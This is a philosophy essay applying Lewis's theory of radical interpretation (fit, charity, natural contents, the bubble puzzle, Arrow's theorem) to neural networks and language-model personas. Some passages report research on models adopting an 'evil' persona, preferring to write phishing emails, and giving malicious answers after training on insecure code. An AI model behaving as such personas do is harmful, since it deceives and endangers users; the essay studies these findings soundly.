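A single instance can still seem to change all its beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that a prompt to act as a villain immediately inverts a model's quasi-beliefs, and asks whether the conversation partner is then someone else. Beckmann and Butlin take this possibility seriously and define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognize again and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. On their "instance-persona" view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On their "model-persona" view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces a particular persona, so everyone who talks to the model's assistant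 persona is talking to the same mind.

They also ran a small experiment on how personas persist. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to describe itself as conscious. Then they edited the numbers stored for its own earlier words, moving them about 15 percent toward the usual assistant persona, and left the text unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. They describe the result as preliminary, but it suggests that a persona depends partly on inner states the model carries forward, not only on the transcript.

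In Lewis's formula for fit, new evidence changes a subject's credences but not its basic values. So an interpreter could describe a switch from assistant to villain in three ways:

- One subject has changed its basic values, which the formula doesn't allow for.
- One subject has stopped and another has begun, as on the instance-persona view. Each can then have constant values of its own.
- One subject has wanted all along to play whatever character the text calls for, and has learned that it now calls for a villain.

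The villain has a desire to do harm under the first two descriptions but not under the third. Further tests of the model's coherence might not resolve this disagreement, since a skilled performer and a succession of coherent characters could give the same answers.

There is some evidence that a model's inner preference states vary with its persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it likes a task. In the ordinary assistant, activation along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. In an evil persona, it is high for phishing. If the model were a performer with its own preferences, we might expect some inner state to rank phishing low whichever persona it played. The probe didn't reveal one, but it may have picked out only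 the preferences of the character being played.

If personas are natural groupings, they could also serve as Lewis's kinds. Each conversation with the assistant would be an individual, and the assistant persona would be its kind. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study that had models play 275 roles. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation in activations across the roles. In other experiments, training on bad medical advice and training on dangerous sports moved models in very similar directions, as though toward a single "evil" region. But Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the evidence for natural boundaries between personas is still partial. Without such boundaries, an interpreter could treat almost any group of conversations as a kind.

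Some researchers doubt that there is a single correct way to divide AI systems into individuals. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, propose four levels at which to count language models, and *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity. Having several options would be fine for most practical purposes, but for Lewis it would add to the indeterminacy wherever the levels led to different attitudes.

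### The improved principle of charity

Charity also involves a comparison, between the subject and the interpreter. A crude version would assign Karl the interpreter's own beliefs and desires wherever possible. Lewis thought this unfair to someone who had lived a different life, so he suggested a two-part improvement.

There must be a common inductive method, meaning a way of getting from evidence to degrees of belief, that leads from our history of evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's history of evidence to roughly his. There must also be a common system of basic values that yields roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his.

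Suppose Karl grew up where every mushroom was poisonous. Charity lets us say that he believes the mushrooms in our kitchen are dangerous and wants to throw them out, because we would believe and want the same if we had his evidence. We don't need to attribute to him an unusual way of reasoning or a basic hatred of mushrooms.

Lewis wrote "approximately" because training can also affect a person's inductive method and basic values. Karl may have learned to avoid hasty generalizations, or to like raw eel. Coming to like eel isn't drawing a conclusion from evidence. Lewis would have built these effects into the principle if common sense told us exactly what they are. Since it doesn't, he recommended ignoring them and not applying the principle too strictly.

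### Whether training gives a network evidence

The network's training history could count as evidence, which charity requires the network's beliefs to reflect, or as training in Lewis's sense, which changes how the network reasons and what it values.

Suppose engineers trained the lamp-and-coin network by trial and error. On each trial, a program checked for a coin under the button, calculated a score and adjusted the weights. The coin was there in 90 percent of trials with the lamp lit and 10 percent of trials with it unlit. The network's only input was the lamp. The coins and the scores affected it only through changes to its weights.

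This is arguably evidence, because if the coins had been under the unlit lamps, the network would have ended up pressing in the dark. Its final state therefore depends on the facts about coins in much the way that a belief should. People also keep beliefs long after forgetting how they acquired them. But a person who has forgotten a lesson did once hear it, while coins had no effect on the network's state until the program changed its weights. In this respect, training is more like natural selection, which can produce an animal that is born afraid of snakes without having received its ancestors' evidence about them.

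We could also count the training program as part of the subject. This larger subject receives information about coins. When training ends, it can no longer learn but keeps what it has learned, like a person who can't form new memories. This is the best way to treat the frequency of coins as evidence. It doesn't work for everything in the score, because the engineers decided that a coin was worth 2 points, rather than the program discovering that coins were good.

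Each change to the weights combines the facts about coins with the engineers' decision about their worth. In each of these three courses of training, pressing has the same average score:

| Coins when lit, unlit | Score for a coin | Score for pressing | Average when lit, unlit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | +2 | −1 | +0.8, −0.8 |
| 10%, 90% | −2 | +1 | +0.8, −0.8 |
| 60%, 40% | +8 | −4 | +0.8, −0.8 |

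A program that adjusts the weights toward higher average scores would push them in the same direction in all three cases. The rows match the money-seeking, money-losing and high-stakes assignments. So Lewis's interpreter can't tell from the weights alone which of these courses of training the network had, and charity can help only because the interpreter also has the training record.

While a language model is learning to predict text, each correct token becomes part of its input for predicting the next one. Because the model receives the text, it more plausibly counts as the model's evidence than the ratings people later give to the model's replies, which never appear among its inputs.

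Some effects of later training are hard to see as responses to evidence. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model gave malicious answers, such as violent recommendations, on half of the test questions. Models trained on secure code never did. No sensible inductive method leads from insecure code to the conclusion that violence is a good idea. Beckmann and Butlin explain that such training can work by adding a fixed quantity to the model's activations along a direction that already existed, which shifts its whole personality. This seems much more like acquiring a taste than learning from evidence.

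But they also report that examples of risky financial advice in a model's prompt can make it adopt the evil persona, with no change to its weights. Those examples are inputs, so they should count as evidence if anything does. The model may be treating them as evidence about which character it is supposed to play. If so, it could have drawn a similar conclusion from the insecure code. Whether training provided evidence then depends on whether the subject is the persona, whose values changed, or a performer working out which character to play.

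### Charity about belief

Suppose first that the lamp-and-coin network's training does count as evidence. To see what it ought to believe, we need an inductive method. A simple family of methods gives the next trial a credence of

(k + m/2) / (n + m)

after k coins in n trials. The number m measures caution. A subject with this method reasons as if it had begun with m imaginary trials, half of them with a coin. If the network had 500 trials with the lamp lit and found 450 coins, m = 2 gives a credence of 451/502, or about 0.9. For the unlit lamp, it gives about 0.1. These are the money-seeking credences.

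The money-losing assignment gives the network a credence of 0.1 in a coin when the lamp is lit. No method in this family gives that result, because finding more coins always raises the credence, and it never falls below 0.5 when most trials have had a coin. The network would have to expect the opposite of what it had usually found. Anyone who reasoned that way about everything would not have ended up with our beliefs, so charity excludes this assignment.

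The high-stakes credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are less perverse, but they would require m = 1,500, which makes the network extremely cautious. A person who used this method and had been burned by a stove ten times out of ten would put the chance of another burn at just over 50 percent. We wouldn't have the beliefs we do if we reasoned like that, so charity excludes this assignment as well. The argument is weaker if the training was short. With nine coins in ten trials, m = 30 would be enough, and charity only requires the common method to fit approximately.

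The coin-indifferent assignment is compatible with any credences about coins, so charity sets its credences to 0.9 and 0.1 without changing its desires. If training counts as evidence, then charity about belief rules out all but the money-seeking and coin-indifferent assignments.

If training doesn't count, the network has never had any evidence about coins. Under a strict reading of charity, we then couldn't say that it connects coins with lamps. That would exclude even the money-seeking assignment and leave only the coin-indifferent one. But Lewis didn't want us to be strict where training may have changed how a subject reasons. Training could have given the network a built-in expectation about lamps and coins that no evidence supports. If we allow for this, charity about belief excludes very little, and all four assignments may remain.

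The lenient approach suits a network better. Lewis's advice to ignore the effects of training makes sense for Karl, who would still have had a human mind if he had grown up elsewhere, but a network without the effects of its training is just random weights.

### Charity about desire

The money-seeking and coin-indifferent assignments can now attribute the same beliefs to the network, so only charity about desire can help us choose between them. There are at least three standards for what the network ought to want.

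One possible standard for charity is human values, which Lewis's improved principle requires when the interpreter is human. By this standard, both assignments give the network a basic desire that would be odd in a person. Hardly anyone wants to press a button just because a lamp is on. The money-seeking assignment is more familiar, since most people want money, but Lewis's principle is about basic values, and few people value coins for their own sake. We want them because we believe they will buy food, comfort or time with friends. The network has no such beliefs, so combining human basic values with its beliefs doesn't produce a desire for coins.

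Another standard is the values typical of the network's kind. This seems fairer, since we don't call a cat irrational for wanting to eat mice. But we know what cats want partly because we can watch them hunt, eat and lose interest once they are full. If every member of the network's kind has the same single input, looking at more of them doesn't help. The standard is useful only if some members have other inputs, like the factory's machines with working sensors. Those machines pressed when they detected a coin in the dark, which is evidence that they wanted coins, but a kind made up of networks with identical weights provides no such evidence.

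Williams suggests a third standard. He takes the correct interpretation to be the one that makes the subject most reasonable, which includes wanting what there is reason to want as well as reasoning consistently. This version of charity is normative, since it favors attributing desires the subject has reason to have, whether or not we or others of the subject's kind share them.

It is hard to say what a lamp-and-coin network has reason to want. It has no needs that money would meet and gets no enjoyment from pressing buttons, so a desire for coins seems no better supported than a desire to press buttons. Williams ties reasons for belief to a system's purpose. If this extends to desire, the network has reason to want coins because its training favored pressing buttons because it produced coins, which would favor the money-seeking assignment. But having the function of obtaining something doesn't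 obviously give a subject a reason to want it, since a person trained from childhood to serve a tyrant has no reason to want the tyrant to prosper.

### The charge of reading our values into the machine

The obvious complaint about the human standard is that interpreters who use it find human desires in a network only because they put them there. This is largely true of the lamp-and-coin network. Nothing about the network makes human values more relevant to it than any others, and wanting money is familiar to us because of what we are like.

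The complaint is less convincing for language models, because they learned from text that people wrote. Representing what a worried parent cares about helps a model predict what that parent will say next. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment on models that had only been trained to predict text. Moving their activations in the direction associated with the assistant in finished models made them produce helpful human characters with agreeable traits. So part of the assistant's character seems to come from human writing and not only from the company's later training. This history gives us a reason to expect such a persona to want recognizably human things.

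Some critics object to attributing any desires to these characters. Keeling and Street (2026) describe an "illusionist" view on which the characters are projections in the user's mind and have no mental states. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) replies to such critics that ordinary practice gives us a defeasible reason to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, though attributing consciousness calls for more caution. This argument should appeal to Lewis, who took his constraints from ordinary practice. The argument supports attributing some desires to a model but doesn't show that they are like ours.

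Human text also contains plenty of cruelty, and a model's evil persona comes from that text as much as its helpful one does. Training on human writing is therefore a reason to expect a model to have desires that some people have, but those may not be desires that people ought to have. If a villain persona consistently tries to deceive people, an interpreter would be wrong to insist, on grounds of charity, that it secretly means well.

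The argument from human text also depends on the subject being a persona. If the subject is instead a performer that produces all the characters, its desire may be to continue the text convincingly. Very few people have that as a basic desire, and learning from human text would teach the performer about human values without giving it those values.

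## Ruling out contrived contents

The assignments considered so far all concern ordinary things such as coins, lamps and buttons. Many others fit a subject's behavior equally well but concern things so contrived that no language has a word for them. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis argued that the causes and effects of a subject's states can't exclude these assignments, so the interpreter also has to consider what the attitudes are about.

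### Swapping worlds

Lewis calls two possible worlds equivalent if the subject has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Every ordinary world is equivalent to some very strange ones. In some of these, the things the subject never observes break all the patterns it has observed. In others, everything unobserved is horribly nasty.

As with the lamp-and-coin network, fit depends only on the totals and averages for each class of equivalent worlds. So an interpreter can take an ordinary world and a strange one from the same class and swap their credences and values. The new assignment fits exactly the same behavior after the same evidence.

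Suppose Karl has seen hundreds of emeralds, all of them green. He buys a stranger a share in a mine whose stones he will never see or hear about. He values the gift at 10 if those stones are green and at 0 if they are blue, and he values keeping his money at 5.

| Worlds where Karl buys the share | Sensible assignment | Swapped assignment |
|---|---|---|
| The unseen emeralds are green | credence 0.9, value 10 | credence 0.1, value 0 |
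| The unseen emeralds are blue | credence 0.1, value 0 | credence 0.9, value 10 |
| Expected value of buying | 9 | 9 |

On both assignments, buying is better than keeping the money. But on the swapped one, Karl expects and hopes that the emeralds he hasn't seen are blue. He expects emeralds to be "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. In this version, a thing is grue if Karl observes it and it is green, or if he never observes it and it is blue. Every emerald he has seen is both green and grue, so his evidence is consistent with both beliefs.

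Asking the subject what he wants wouldn't rule out contrived contents. In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz (2006) imagines Mary, who orders mushroom soup. An interpreter suggests that she wants soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is observing it. Mary may say that she wants ordinary mushroom soup, but perhaps she thinks "ordinary mushroom soup" means the kind that turns into a kangaroo.

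### Eligible contents

Lewis's solution is that some contents are more eligible, or suitable, than others to be what someone believes or wants. Eligibility depends on how natural the properties involved are. Sharing a natural property makes things genuinely alike. Having unit charge is perfectly natural, and most everyday properties are natural to a lesser degree. Green is more natural than grue, because a green stone and a blue one can both be grue without being alike in color. So, other things equal, Karl believes that emeralds are green rather than grue.

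The same goes for desires. Lewis contrasts a basic desire to live a long life with a basic desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Someone who knew they were born on a Tuesday would behave the same way with either desire. The second is much less natural, so an interpreter should attribute the first.

On Lewis's view, a system has the more natural content unless something makes that content a worse fit. He takes an example from Saul Kripke, who invented "quaddition", an operation that gives the same answers as addition until one of the numbers exceeds some bound, after which the answer is always 5. If a network takes numbers of up to three digits and outputs their sums, and the bound is 1,000, no input could show whether it is adding or quadding. For Lewis, that is enough for it to be adding. A person can intend to quadd,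 for example by explicitly deciding to do it to tease philosophers, but that decision makes adding a worse fit.

Lewis thinks that being fairly natural is part of what makes something the content of a state. So he doesn't offer the presumption as a discovery about human psychology, and no prior fact about what people think could prove it wrong.

### A gruesome assignment for the network

We can easily build a contrived version of the money-seeking assignment for the lamp-and-coin network. Let a "poin" be either a coin lying under the button during training or a pebble lying there afterward. The gruesome assignment replaces coins with poins and keeps all the numbers the same, so it fits the network's behavior equally well. Under this assignment, now that training is over, the network expects pebbles under lit lamps and wants them.

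The training record doesn't count against this assignment. Every coin under the button during training was also a poin, so learning from frequencies gives the same credence in both. The engineers' score for coins was also a score for poins.

A poin is a coin or a pebble, depending on the date. Eligibility rules out poin as a content because it is odd and nothing the network does favors it. The case would be different if the network had a clock and a camera and began pressing for pebbles the day training ended.

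A preference for short descriptions couldn't replace naturalness here. Suppose a language had the word "poin" and another word for the reverse, a pebble during training or a coin afterward. Speakers of that language would need to mention a date to define "coin". Lewis makes a similar point about laws of nature. We can state any theory, however complicated, in one short axiom by inventing a predicate that applies to everything in just those worlds where the theory is true. So some vocabularies have to be better than others, regardless of which language anyone speaks.

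### The bubble puzzle

*Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) extends Lewis's argument to a more sweeping misinterpretation. Karl sees banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw, and hits the near end so that the notes will fly up and he can catch them. We would normally explain this by saying that he wants to be rich. But we could explain it equally well by saying that he believes the world is normal only within a few hundred miles of him, wants to be rich in such a world, and gives hardly any credence to the world being normal everywhere.

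Williams uses "bubble" for the part of the world that fixes Karl's evidence and actions. For every world Karl might live in, there is another with the same bubble and nothing outside it. The two worlds are equivalent in Lewis's sense, so an interpreter can move all of Karl's credence from the ordinary world to the one containing only the bubble, with matching changes to his values.

No evidence could refute this interpretation. If we give Karl a telescope, the light from a star reaches him inside his bubble, and the same light reaches him in the twin world, where no star emitted it. His bubble covers his whole life, so if he travels, it includes the places he visits. If he says that there are distant stars, he makes the same sounds in both worlds.

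Further choices wouldn't refute it either. Directly choosing whether a fly on Alpha Centauri dies would help, but Karl can only do things nearby that might lead to its death. Even if God offered to bring about whatever Karl chose, Karl would have to indicate his choice inside the bubble.

An ordinary skeptic accepts that Karl has thoughts about stars but doubts that he knows anything about them. The bubble puzzle raises doubt about whether he has thoughts about stars at all. If both interpretations were correct, there would be no fact about whether Karl was thinking of stars or only of a region where things look as if there were stars.

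The size of the bubble depends on what counts as evidence and action. If Karl's evidence when he looks at the sky includes the stars themselves, his bubble is vast, though it still has an edge. If his evidence is only a pattern of sensations, the bubble extends no farther than Karl.

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, thinks perception can solve the puzzle. If Karl's perceptual states represent things as a meter apart, he can chain such distances together and think about something 200 meters away, even if his bubble extends only 100 meters. Williams replies that functions may be too coarse to distinguish real distance from a contrived relation that matches it inside the bubble.

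Lewis's own version of the argument has a technical flaw. It assumes evidential decision theory, and Williams shows that swapping single worlds can fail on the causal version that Lewis preferred. In his example, an agent is deciding whether to announce a progressive tax and thinks there may be hellfire outside the bubble. (The credences here are adjusted slightly so that they add up to 1.)

| World | Credence and value | After swapping the two "announce" worlds |
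|---|---|---|
| Hellfire outside, announce | 0.01, −100 | 0.49, 10 |
| Hellfire outside, don't announce | 0.01, −100 | 0.01, −100 |
| Ordinary world, announce | 0.49, 10 | 0.01, −100 |
| Ordinary world, don't announce | 0.49, 0 | 0.49, 0 |

Causal decision theory weights each outcome by the agent's total credence in the background conditions, which the agent can't affect. Before the swap, announcing is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8. Afterward, the agent's credence in hellfire is 0.5, so announcing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. The agent would still prefer announcing to not announcing, which is now worth −50. But a third option worth 0 under either background condition would have been worse than announcing before the swap and would now be the best.

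If the interpreter exchanges the two backgrounds completely, moving the "don't announce" worlds as well, every act keeps its original value and the puzzle returns. Lewis was therefore right about the conclusion, although his method needs this repair.

### The network's own bubble

The lamp-and-coin network's bubble contains the lamp and the button but not the coin. One method Williams gives for twisting an assignment divides the credence in a class equally among its worlds and gives each world the value of the whole class.

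We can level the money-seeking assignment. Among the worlds where the lamp is lit and the network presses, those with a coin have 0.9 of the credence and a value of 1, while those without have 0.1 and a value of −1. The average value is 0.8, so after leveling, each group has half of the credence and a value of 0.8. Likewise, all worlds where the network presses with the lamp unlit get a value of −0.8. The result is the coin-indifferent assignment.

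The network's version of the bubble interpretation is one we already had. It is reasonable to say that a network with a single input has no opinions about coins, although it is absurd to say that Karl has no definite thoughts about anything beyond his reach.

Eligibility also explains only part of what is wrong with the bubble interpretation of Karl. An empty region is very simple, so only the irregular edge of the bubble is contrived. The more obvious objection is that nobody with Karl's evidence should expect the world to end just beyond his reach. That objection relies on charity about belief, which helps much less with a network that has never received evidence about coins.

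### Tokens or Paris

If a language model's evidence is the text it receives and its acts are the text it produces, its bubble contains only text. Every world then has a twin in which the model receives the same text but France does not exist.

One state of the model typically arises when a text asks for the capital of France, and it makes "Paris" likely to come next. Its content might be that Paris is the capital of France, or that the token "Paris" follows these tokens. The model could believe both, just as a person can know the fact and also know how the sentence ends, so the question is whether it has the belief about the city at all.

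The state's content has to suit all the circumstances in which the state arises. Besides the original prompt, these might include "France is governed from", the original prompt in Japanese, and a request for directions to the French parliament. To cover them all, the token content has to be a long list of strings and their continuations, and what unites the list is that the strings are all about the same city. This is the sort of disjunction that makes grue less eligible than green. The token content looks more natural when we consider only a single prompt, because a token is an entry in a fixed list and which token follows another is just a matter of order, whereas being a capital depends on laws and governments.

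Saying that "Paris" is what people usually write in such places would shorten the list, but the content would then no longer be only about tokens, because people are outside the bubble too.

This argument is stronger the more widely the model uses the state. The edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome changed only some of its related answers, so the edited state is a weaker candidate for a belief about the tower.

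Lewis's narrow contents fall between contents about tokens and contents about Paris itself. In the narrow sense, Pierre believes only that a city called "Londres" is pretty. Similarly, a model could believe that a city called "Paris" is the capital of a country called "France". This is more than a belief about tokens, because it would be false if there were no such city.

But even this may attribute too much to a model that has received only text. A narrow content would also have to fit a model trained on the texts of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary community, and those texts may have nothing to do with cities.

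Image input would help with this problem. If the model also learned from captioned photographs and maps, the imaginary community would have to use the same words with the same pictures, which would rule out many alternative meanings. Image input would also make the token content more contrived, because the list would have to include arrays of pixels as well as strings. Tool use would lengthen the list further. For example, a model asked to book a flight to the French capital might send a booking program the code for a Paris airport.

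Images and tool calls don't take the model outside its bubble. Images reach it as numbers and its tool calls leave it as text, so there is still a twin world where it gets the same pictures and program replies but the city doesn't exist. If we count the photographed street as the model's evidence, or booking the flight as its act, the bubble grows, but most of France remains outside it. Images and tools therefore strengthen the case for contents about the world only if we already prefer contents that unify many inputs and outputs.

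They might do more to rule out contrived contents if Chalmers is right about perception. His argument concerns people, but a network with states that represent distances in a photographed scene might also use those contents in thoughts about places it has never received pictures of. A model that receives only text has no such states to start from.

### How much naturalness explains

Philosophers disagree about how much Lewis relied on naturalness, and about how much anyone should. On one reading, it is the main thing he added. Hilary Putnam had argued that almost any consistent theory comes out true if its words can stand for anything, and Stalnaker presents naturalness as Lewis's answer, which is that words have to stand for fairly natural things. Stalnaker doubts that this solution carries over from language to thought unless thoughts also have word-like parts, which Lewis didn't want to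 assume. The worry clearly applies to networks, where an interpreter may find a pattern of activations in which no part corresponds to "green".

Schwarz thinks this reading is mistaken. In *Against magnetism*, he finds no evidence that Lewis ever held that the naturalness of candidate meanings helps determine what our words mean. He thinks Lewis was only defending a theory on Putnam's terms. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride say they have decisive evidence that Lewis did hold the view, but in *Lewis on magnetism* Schwarz isn't convinced.

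In his 2006 paper, Schwarz allows naturalness a small role in Lewis's account of thought but argues that Lewis could have dropped it without much loss. A basic desire for a saucer of mud is one of Lewis's favorite examples of an unintelligible desire. But mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup, so something else must exclude that desire, such as our shared knowledge of what people want. The same knowledge would exclude a desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo. If physics discovers which properties are natural, common sense would also have to make physics the final authority on what people believe and want, and Schwarz doubts that it does.

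Elliott similarly counts naturalness as only one of several factors in Lewis's principles of humanity and considers it mostly a distraction.

This doesn't help much with networks, though it may be right about people. We know a lot by common sense about what people want, but this knowledge doesn't cover what a lamp-and-coin network wants, so we haven't known all along that networks don't want poins. An interpreter of networks therefore needs a general rule against contrived contents more than an interpreter of people does.

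*The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, by Weatherson, takes the middle position that naturalness affects content only by affecting what it is rational to believe. After seeing many green emeralds, Karl has enough evidence to believe that all emeralds are green but not that they are all grue. Charity favors interpretations that give Karl rational beliefs, so it favors interpreting him as believing that all emeralds are green.

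Weatherson says the naturalness that matters here differs from the kind that matters in physics. People can easily generalize about colors, though colors have little role in the laws of nature. Being an electron is extremely natural, but someone who didn't know that couldn't safely generalize from one electron to the next. He adds that everyone needs some epistemic distinction like this, because otherwise the emeralds we have seen would give us equal reason to expect the next one to be green, blue or red.

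On this view, the network's training gives it more reason to expect coins than poins. It is less clear why the network couldn't want poins, because basic desires aren't inferred from evidence.

### Reasons in place of naturalness

Williams would rather explain the preference for natural contents than assume it. In the interview *The Nature of Representation* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2015), he compares the problem to measuring length without mentioning units. One community says the length of a table is 2, and its neighbors say it is 6 and a bit. Neither is wrong, but neither number has a special connection to the table. Requiring natural contents might be a similarly arbitrary choice. Williams thinks charity is different, because we interpret people partly so that we can offer them reasons, which only works if they respond to reasons.

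The preference for natural contents then follows from charity. Williams argues that contrived properties don't explain anything, so a subject who used them to make sense of its observations would be responding poorly to its evidence. That is why the grue interpretation of Karl is wrong. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021), a summary of his book, therefore supplements the physical facts with facts about when beliefs and actions are justified, instead of a separate rule about naturalness.

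Chalmers doubts that good reasoning of this kind helps determine what a subject thinks. We can easily imagine people with no morals and, with a little more effort, people who never learn from experience, but it is hard to imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions. He suspects that only deduction and the choice of means to ends are essential to having attitudes with content. The objection is serious for networks because training could leave a network with very odd habits of generalizing, and our method of interpretation alone shouldn't rule those out.

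### Coins or lamps

None of these views gives a good reason to choose between the money-seeking and coin-indifferent assignments. If naturalness means closeness to physics, the coin-indifferent assignment may even be the more natural one. Whether a lamp is shining or a button is down is a fairly simple physical matter, while a metal disc is a coin only because of mints, laws and shops.

On the alternative to the money-seeking assignment, the network wants to press the button unless the lamp is unlit, and in that case wants not to press it. Someone who prefers the money-seeking assignment could object that this desire resembles the contrived one of Lewis's odd character, who wants a long life unless born on a Monday. But a close variant, on which the network wants the button to match the lamp, has no exceptions.

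Lewis meant eligibility to exclude severely gerrymandered contents, and neither of these desires has one. Choosing between them is more like choosing between a desire for mud and a desire for mushroom soup, where one may be stranger but both have ordinary objects. Williams's appeal to reasons doesn't settle the choice either, because it is unclear what this network has reason to want.

### Categories that seem unnatural to us

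A trained network may also classify things in ways that seem arbitrary to people. Suppose a network sorts photographs of mushrooms and groups together several kinds that look nothing alike to us. These kinds might share a chemical that slightly changes how they reflect light, or they might only have been photographed with the same faulty camera.

If the mushrooms that the network groups together share a chemical, the grouping matches a natural category that nobody had noticed. Lewis denied that properties become natural because people take an interest in them, so a content about that chemical would be eligible. If the camera is responsible for the grouping, no natural property of mushrooms matches it, and an interpreter would do better to attribute a content about photographs. How arbitrary a grouping looks to us is therefore a poor guide to which contents are eligible.

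This answer depends on naturalness being independent of us. Weatherson leaves open whether the epistemic kind of naturalness depends on how humans in fact generalize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a more skeptical view, on which people who call some properties more natural than others are projecting their own concerns onto the world. If either is right, an interpreter who excludes contrived contents is judging the network by human habits of thought.

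If we instead used the network's habits, and counted as natural whatever it generalizes about easily, we would exclude very little, because poins would be natural for any network that generalized about them easily. The rule also wouldn't let us choose between coins and poins for the lamp-and-coin network, which has no habits that distinguish them.

Williams's theory has a similar gap. Williams says that to make predictions about an alien psychology, we would need either to know how it was organized and what counted as rational for it, or to have a theory of rationality that presupposed nothing about the thinker. For a fully known network, we can learn the organization from the weights and wiring, but not what is rational for the network.

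## Weighing constraints that conflict

Charity and the rule against contrived contents are easiest to apply when several assignments fit a network's behavior equally well. With an imperfect network, they may favor an assignment that fits its behavior less well than another. The interpreter must then decide how much weight to give each constraint.

Suppose the lamp-and-coin machine displays a price in whole cents, from 1 to 50. The lamp is either lit or unlit, so the machine's network has 100 possible inputs. A coin is worth 50 cents. During training, one lay under the button 90 percent of the time when the lamp was lit and 10 percent of the time when it was unlit. If training counts as evidence, a network that wants money should pay any price below 45 cents when the lamp is lit and any price below 5 cents when it isn't.

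This network almost does. It presses at prices up to 44 cents when the lamp is lit and up to 4 cents when it is unlit, except when the price ends in 7. With the lamp lit, it will pay 36 or 38 cents for the same chance of a coin, but not 37.

| Assignment | What the network wants | Choices explained, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Money-seeking | Money | 96 |
| Pattern-seeking | To press in exactly the circumstances where it does press | 100 |
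| Lamp-matching | The button down when the lamp is lit and up when it isn't | 86 |

The money-seeking assignment doesn't explain why the network passes up four bargains, at 7, 17, 27 and 37 cents. (At 45 cents lit and 5 cents unlit, pressing breaks even, so either choice fits.)

### Three rankings and a cycle

An interpreter who considered only rationalization would choose the pattern-seeking assignment. Hattiangadi argues in *The Impossibility of Radical Interpretation* that every proposed constraint leads the interpreter to a wrong interpretation when used alone. For example, Karl is neither perfectly rational nor omniscient, so some interpretation of him is more charitable than the true one.

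The interpreter therefore has to combine the constraints, and Hattiangadi models this as an election. Each constraint ranks the candidate interpretations from best to worst, and the interpreter needs a rule that turns these rankings into an overall one. In the version that Elliott discusses, the voters are Ms Charity, Ms Rationalisation and Ms Naturalness. For our network, they might vote like this:

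| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | Pattern-seeking | Money-seeking | Lamp-matching |
| Charity | Money-seeking | Lamp-matching | Pattern-seeking |
| Naturalness | Lamp-matching | Pattern-seeking | Money-seeking |

The charity ranking is based on what people find understandable. In the naturalness ranking, a property counts as more natural the more briefly we can define it in perfectly natural terms, a measure that *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* attributes to Lewis. Lamps, buttons and the shapes of digits rank as more natural than money because, unlike money, they are fairly simple physical things.

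If the majority decides between each pair, pattern-seeking beats money-seeking by two votes to one, money-seeking beats lamp-matching, and lamp-matching beats pattern-seeking. Every assignment loses to one of the others, so there is no winner.

This cycle depends on how we measure naturalness. If we counted contents with many exceptions as the least natural, pattern-seeking would come last on naturalness, and money-seeking would beat both its rivals.

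### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting might simply be a bad rule. But in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the trouble is much more general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he asked which rules for combining rankings meet certain conditions. In terms of interpretation, the conditions are:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
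- It always produces an overall ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every constraint ranks one assignment above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No constraint is a "dictator", meaning one whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows.
- The overall order of two assignments depends only on how each constraint orders those two.

The cycle shows how one rule fails, but Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three candidates and two voters.

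Hattiangadi (2020) argues in *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem* that Arrow's theorem, or a variant of it, applies to Lewis's interpreter. She concludes that radical interpretation is impossible, even for a being who knows every fact that doesn't already involve meaning. Her conclusion follows only if we should expect a way of weighing constraints to meet all of Arrow's conditions.

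### Putting fit first

Elliott thinks the comparison with voting divides the constraints wrongly. On his reading of Lewis, evidence and behavior belong together under fit, because separate constraints for Karl's actual evidence and actual behavior would both leave out what he would have done after different evidence. The remaining constraints make up humanity. Elliott accepts the comparison itself as long as we remember that "fit is foremost" and that humanity is mainly used to choose between assignments that fit equally well.

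Arrow's theorem still applies with two constraints instead of three, but ranking the two in a strict order avoids it. Fit then becomes a dictator in Arrow's sense, because an assignment that fits better always ranks higher, and humanity matters only when two assignments fit equally well.

In an election, a dictator is objectionable because one person can overrule everyone else. Constraints aren't people, so nobody is wronged if one of them always prevails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the term "dictator" is misleading, since even a democratic procedure can have one in this technical sense. An objection to a strict order therefore has to be that it leads to bad interpretations, not just that it has a dictator.

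A strict order that always puts fit first leads to bad interpretations. A seven-averse assignment, on which the network wants money but also strongly dislikes pressing when the price ends in 7, explains all 100 choices, just as the pattern-seeking assignment does. Humanity then sensibly favors the seven-averse assignment, because most of what it attributes is ordinary. But the strict order would also reject the money-seeking assignment if the network had made one slip in a million choices. An assignment like the pattern-seeking one is always available, so we could never say that anyone had made a mistake. That conflicts with Lewis's view that common sense expects only near-enough rationality.

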